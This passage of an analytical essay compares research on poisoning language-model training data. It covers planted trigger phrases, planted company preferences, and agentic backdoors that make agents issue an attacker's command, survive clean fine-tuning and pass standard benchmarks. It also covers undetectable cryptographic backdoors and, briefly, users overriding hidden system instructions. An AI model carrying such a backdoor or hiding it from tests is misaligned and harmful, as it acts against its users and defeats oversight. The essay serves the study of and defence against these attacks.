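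A plausible reason the number stays constant is that honest text doesn't counteract the planted documents. If no honest document contains the phrase, adding honest text gives the model no examples of what should follow it. This is the extreme case of the rare facts discussed earlier, because the only examples are the poisoner's, and the poisoner needs just enough of them for the model to learn the rule.

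Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was also much smaller than today's leading models, so applying their constant number of documents to a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

### When honest text covers the same subject

Graf and colleagues planted claims that favoured one of two rival companies, such as one car maker over another. Honest writers also discuss these companies, so the planted claims were not the only text about them in the training data. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using training text in proportion to model size, and then fine-tuned them on clean examples. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the share of test questions on which the model preferred the favoured company.

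| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before fine-tuning | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the effect was far from proportional to the planted share. In the largest model, reducing the planted text to a hundredth left more than half the effect. At a share of 0.001 per cent, the smallest model saw about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest about 520,000, and the effect was almost four times as large in the largest model. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share, though the larger models may also have learned more from each example.

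### Whether later training removes the effect

Developers usually follow the first stage of training, *pretraining*, with further stages on data they have chosen and checked. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, this further training removed more of the effect in larger models. At a planted share of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The test used only 20 pairs of answers for each pair of companies, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

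Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were planted. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted text was meant to make the agent issue the attacker's chosen command in certain situations.

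Hu and colleagues gave the finished agents 32 attempts at each test task and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. In the most effective version of the attack, the success rate was 13 per cent for the smallest model, 52 per cent for the middle one and 93 per cent for the largest. In a weaker version, it rose from 2 to 10.5 per cent. The later stages did little to remove the behaviour. In the most effective version, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first clean stage and 92.7 per cent after the last.

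The two experiments planted different behaviours, used different later training and measured success differently. Requiring only one success in 32 attempts is a much more lenient test than measuring an average preference, though it is sensible for an agent that acts thousands of times a day. So it is not yet known whether larger models generally keep or lose what a poisoner has planted. The experiment with agents does show that later training on clean data does not reliably remove it.

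0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the 93 per cent result does not show that 250 documents would produce the same rate. At the lowest share Hu and colleagues tested, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still produced the command some of the time.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed that these agents were poisoned. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents almost never issued the attacker's command.

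### Damage to average quality

The averaging theorem concerns a different harm, a shift in what the model learns from everyone. The closest experiment is in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), where Halder, Dey and Pehlevan corrupted increasing shares of the training data and measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C · ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model's size and the length of its training. Average quality therefore depends on the share of corrupted data, unlike the planted behaviour.

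Halder and colleagues expected the exponent a to be 2 if the loss varies smoothly. Corrupting a share ε of the data moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the move. The theorem on averages shows the same pattern for squared distance. The unavoidable error is roughly proportional to the share of poisoners, and the added loss is roughly proportional to the square of that share.

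But the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this with *heavy-tailed* data, in which extreme examples are rare but carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the effect of poisoned ones but also loses some honest information. In their simplified regression model, the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q), and the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. With far more data than parameters, the exponent is 2 − 2/q.

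Suppose that corrupting 1 per cent of the data raises perplexity by 1 per cent, and that q is 4. Reducing the corrupted share to 0.1 per cent would lower the increase in perplexity to 0.01 per cent under the smooth rule, to 0.03 per cent with plentiful data, and only to 0.22 per cent when parameters and data grow together. Heavy tails can therefore make small amounts of corruption more harmful than the smooth rule predicts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cited evidence that gradients from language data are heavy-tailed because most ways of finishing a sentence are rare.

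Halder and colleagues hypothesize that what holds for this regression model also holds for language models. Their training runs also used random corruption, and an attacker who chose the text carefully might do more damage.

### Why neither result implies the other

Souly and colleagues' attack gave the attacker full control over what the model did after the chosen phrase, although the attack is negligible by the averaging theorem's measure. If the honest documents for the largest model were about as long as the planted ones, there were about 155 million of them. If each document counts as a contributor, the theorem gives an unavoidable error of only 0.00016 per cent of Δ, the maximum length allowed for a contributor's vector.

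The theorem doesn't predict this because, as explained earlier, a tiny shift away from the honest average can completely change one rare answer. The experiments don't confirm the theorem either, because the attacks left ordinary accuracy intact and so are no evidence that a model trained on disagreeing contributors must be inaccurate. The experiments also used no defence designed to find the planted documents, whereas the theorem covers every defence that lacks outside information. A filter that recognised those documents would stop the attack, but no filter can distinguish the theorem's poisoners from its honest contributors.

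For anyone deploying a language model now, the experiments are more worrying than the theorem. The attack needs little text, adding honest data does not dilute it, and the usual benchmarks do not detect it. The harm the theorem describes is more gradual, and it is small when poisoners are rare. It becomes the greater concern if fake accounts supply a large share of the text, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect as language models make such accounts cheaper to run.

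The theorem also assumes that the trainer has no trustworthy data, so it applies less well to current models whose developers check their fine-tuning examples. Whether a modest amount of checked data can undo the effects of a huge unchecked set is an empirical question, and Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues answer it differently.

### Fixes without guarantees

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the usual safety measures "alchemical fixes" because developers use them without knowing why or when they work. Testing can cover only a tiny part of what people will ask. About 15 per cent of each day's Google searches are new, and even similar queries can return very different results. A YouTube search for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones.

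Fixed rules and patches that work in one case may not work in the next. After press coverage in 2018, Google corrected gender bias in its translations from Turkish, but the same problem appeared with Hungarian in 2021. Fine-tuning improves typical behaviour but may not improve responses to unexpected prompts. Hidden instructions at the start of a conversation are even weaker, because users have overridden them with their own prompts and a long conversation can push them out of the text the model processes.

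The argument is that nobody can check every input and nobody has proved that the fixes work on the unchecked ones. This doesn't depend on the theorem about averages. It supports the conclusion that the fixes give no guarantee, and the agents that passed ordinary benchmarks illustrate this well. It doesn't show how often the fixes fail, and a fix without a guarantee can still prevent most of the harm.

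El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite a theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues that does limit what testing can detect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. The attacker in that theorem is the company that trains the model or someone working with it, not a member of the public who posts text online. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that training should be decentralised and open to verification.

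### Certified contributors and human judgments

Certifying the people who supply data is the remedy most closely connected to the theorem on averages, because it would lower the share of poisoners. It would also help against planted documents by letting trainers limit how much text any one person contributes. But the theorem doesn't show that certification is practical for the whole web, or that it is worth the loss of anonymous writing.

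El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want large, secure collections of human judgments about what AI systems should say and recommend. They mention Tournesol, a non-profit project that their co-author Lê-Nguyên Hoang was affiliated with. The theorem supports this proposal indirectly, since its trainer lacks trustworthy outside information. But their main reason for the proposal is ethical. They hold that a model should not simply repeat what people write most often, because important subjects such as human rights abuses may get little attention.

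Such a collection would face the same mathematical limit as the training data, because the people who supply judgments disagree, some of them may be malicious, and someone has to combine their answers. However, verifying the contributors to a few million judgments is much easier than verifying whoever wrote trillions of words.

### Regulation and a halt to deployment

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose that regulators adopt a "presumption of non-compliance". A large model would count as violating data-protection and anti-discrimination law until its developer showed otherwise to a well-funded, independent agency. They compare this with the rules for aircraft and medicines.

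The theorems support part of this proposal. A developer who relies only on unverified data cannot prove security against every possible set of poisoners, so it is reasonable not to assume it. But regulators of aircraft and medicines accept evidence that a risk is tolerably small, and the theorems don't determine whether an AI regulator should do the same. Many models might pass that standard, but hardly any would pass one that required proof against the worst case.

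The most far-reaching demand is a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and sale of large AI models and of any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied user data. The case for a moratorium depends on the expected harm exceeding the benefit, narrower restrictions not being enough, and a halt being enforceable. No theorem proves any of these premises.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for the first of these premises with examples such as recommendation systems. About 70 per cent of YouTube views come from the site's recommendations. They estimate that even if only 1 per cent of those recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health, YouTube makes tens of millions of "potentially life-endangering recommendations" a day. That figure includes accurate recommendations on these subjects. To estimate the harm, one would also need to know how many are false, how many people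 act on them, and what those people would have watched otherwise.
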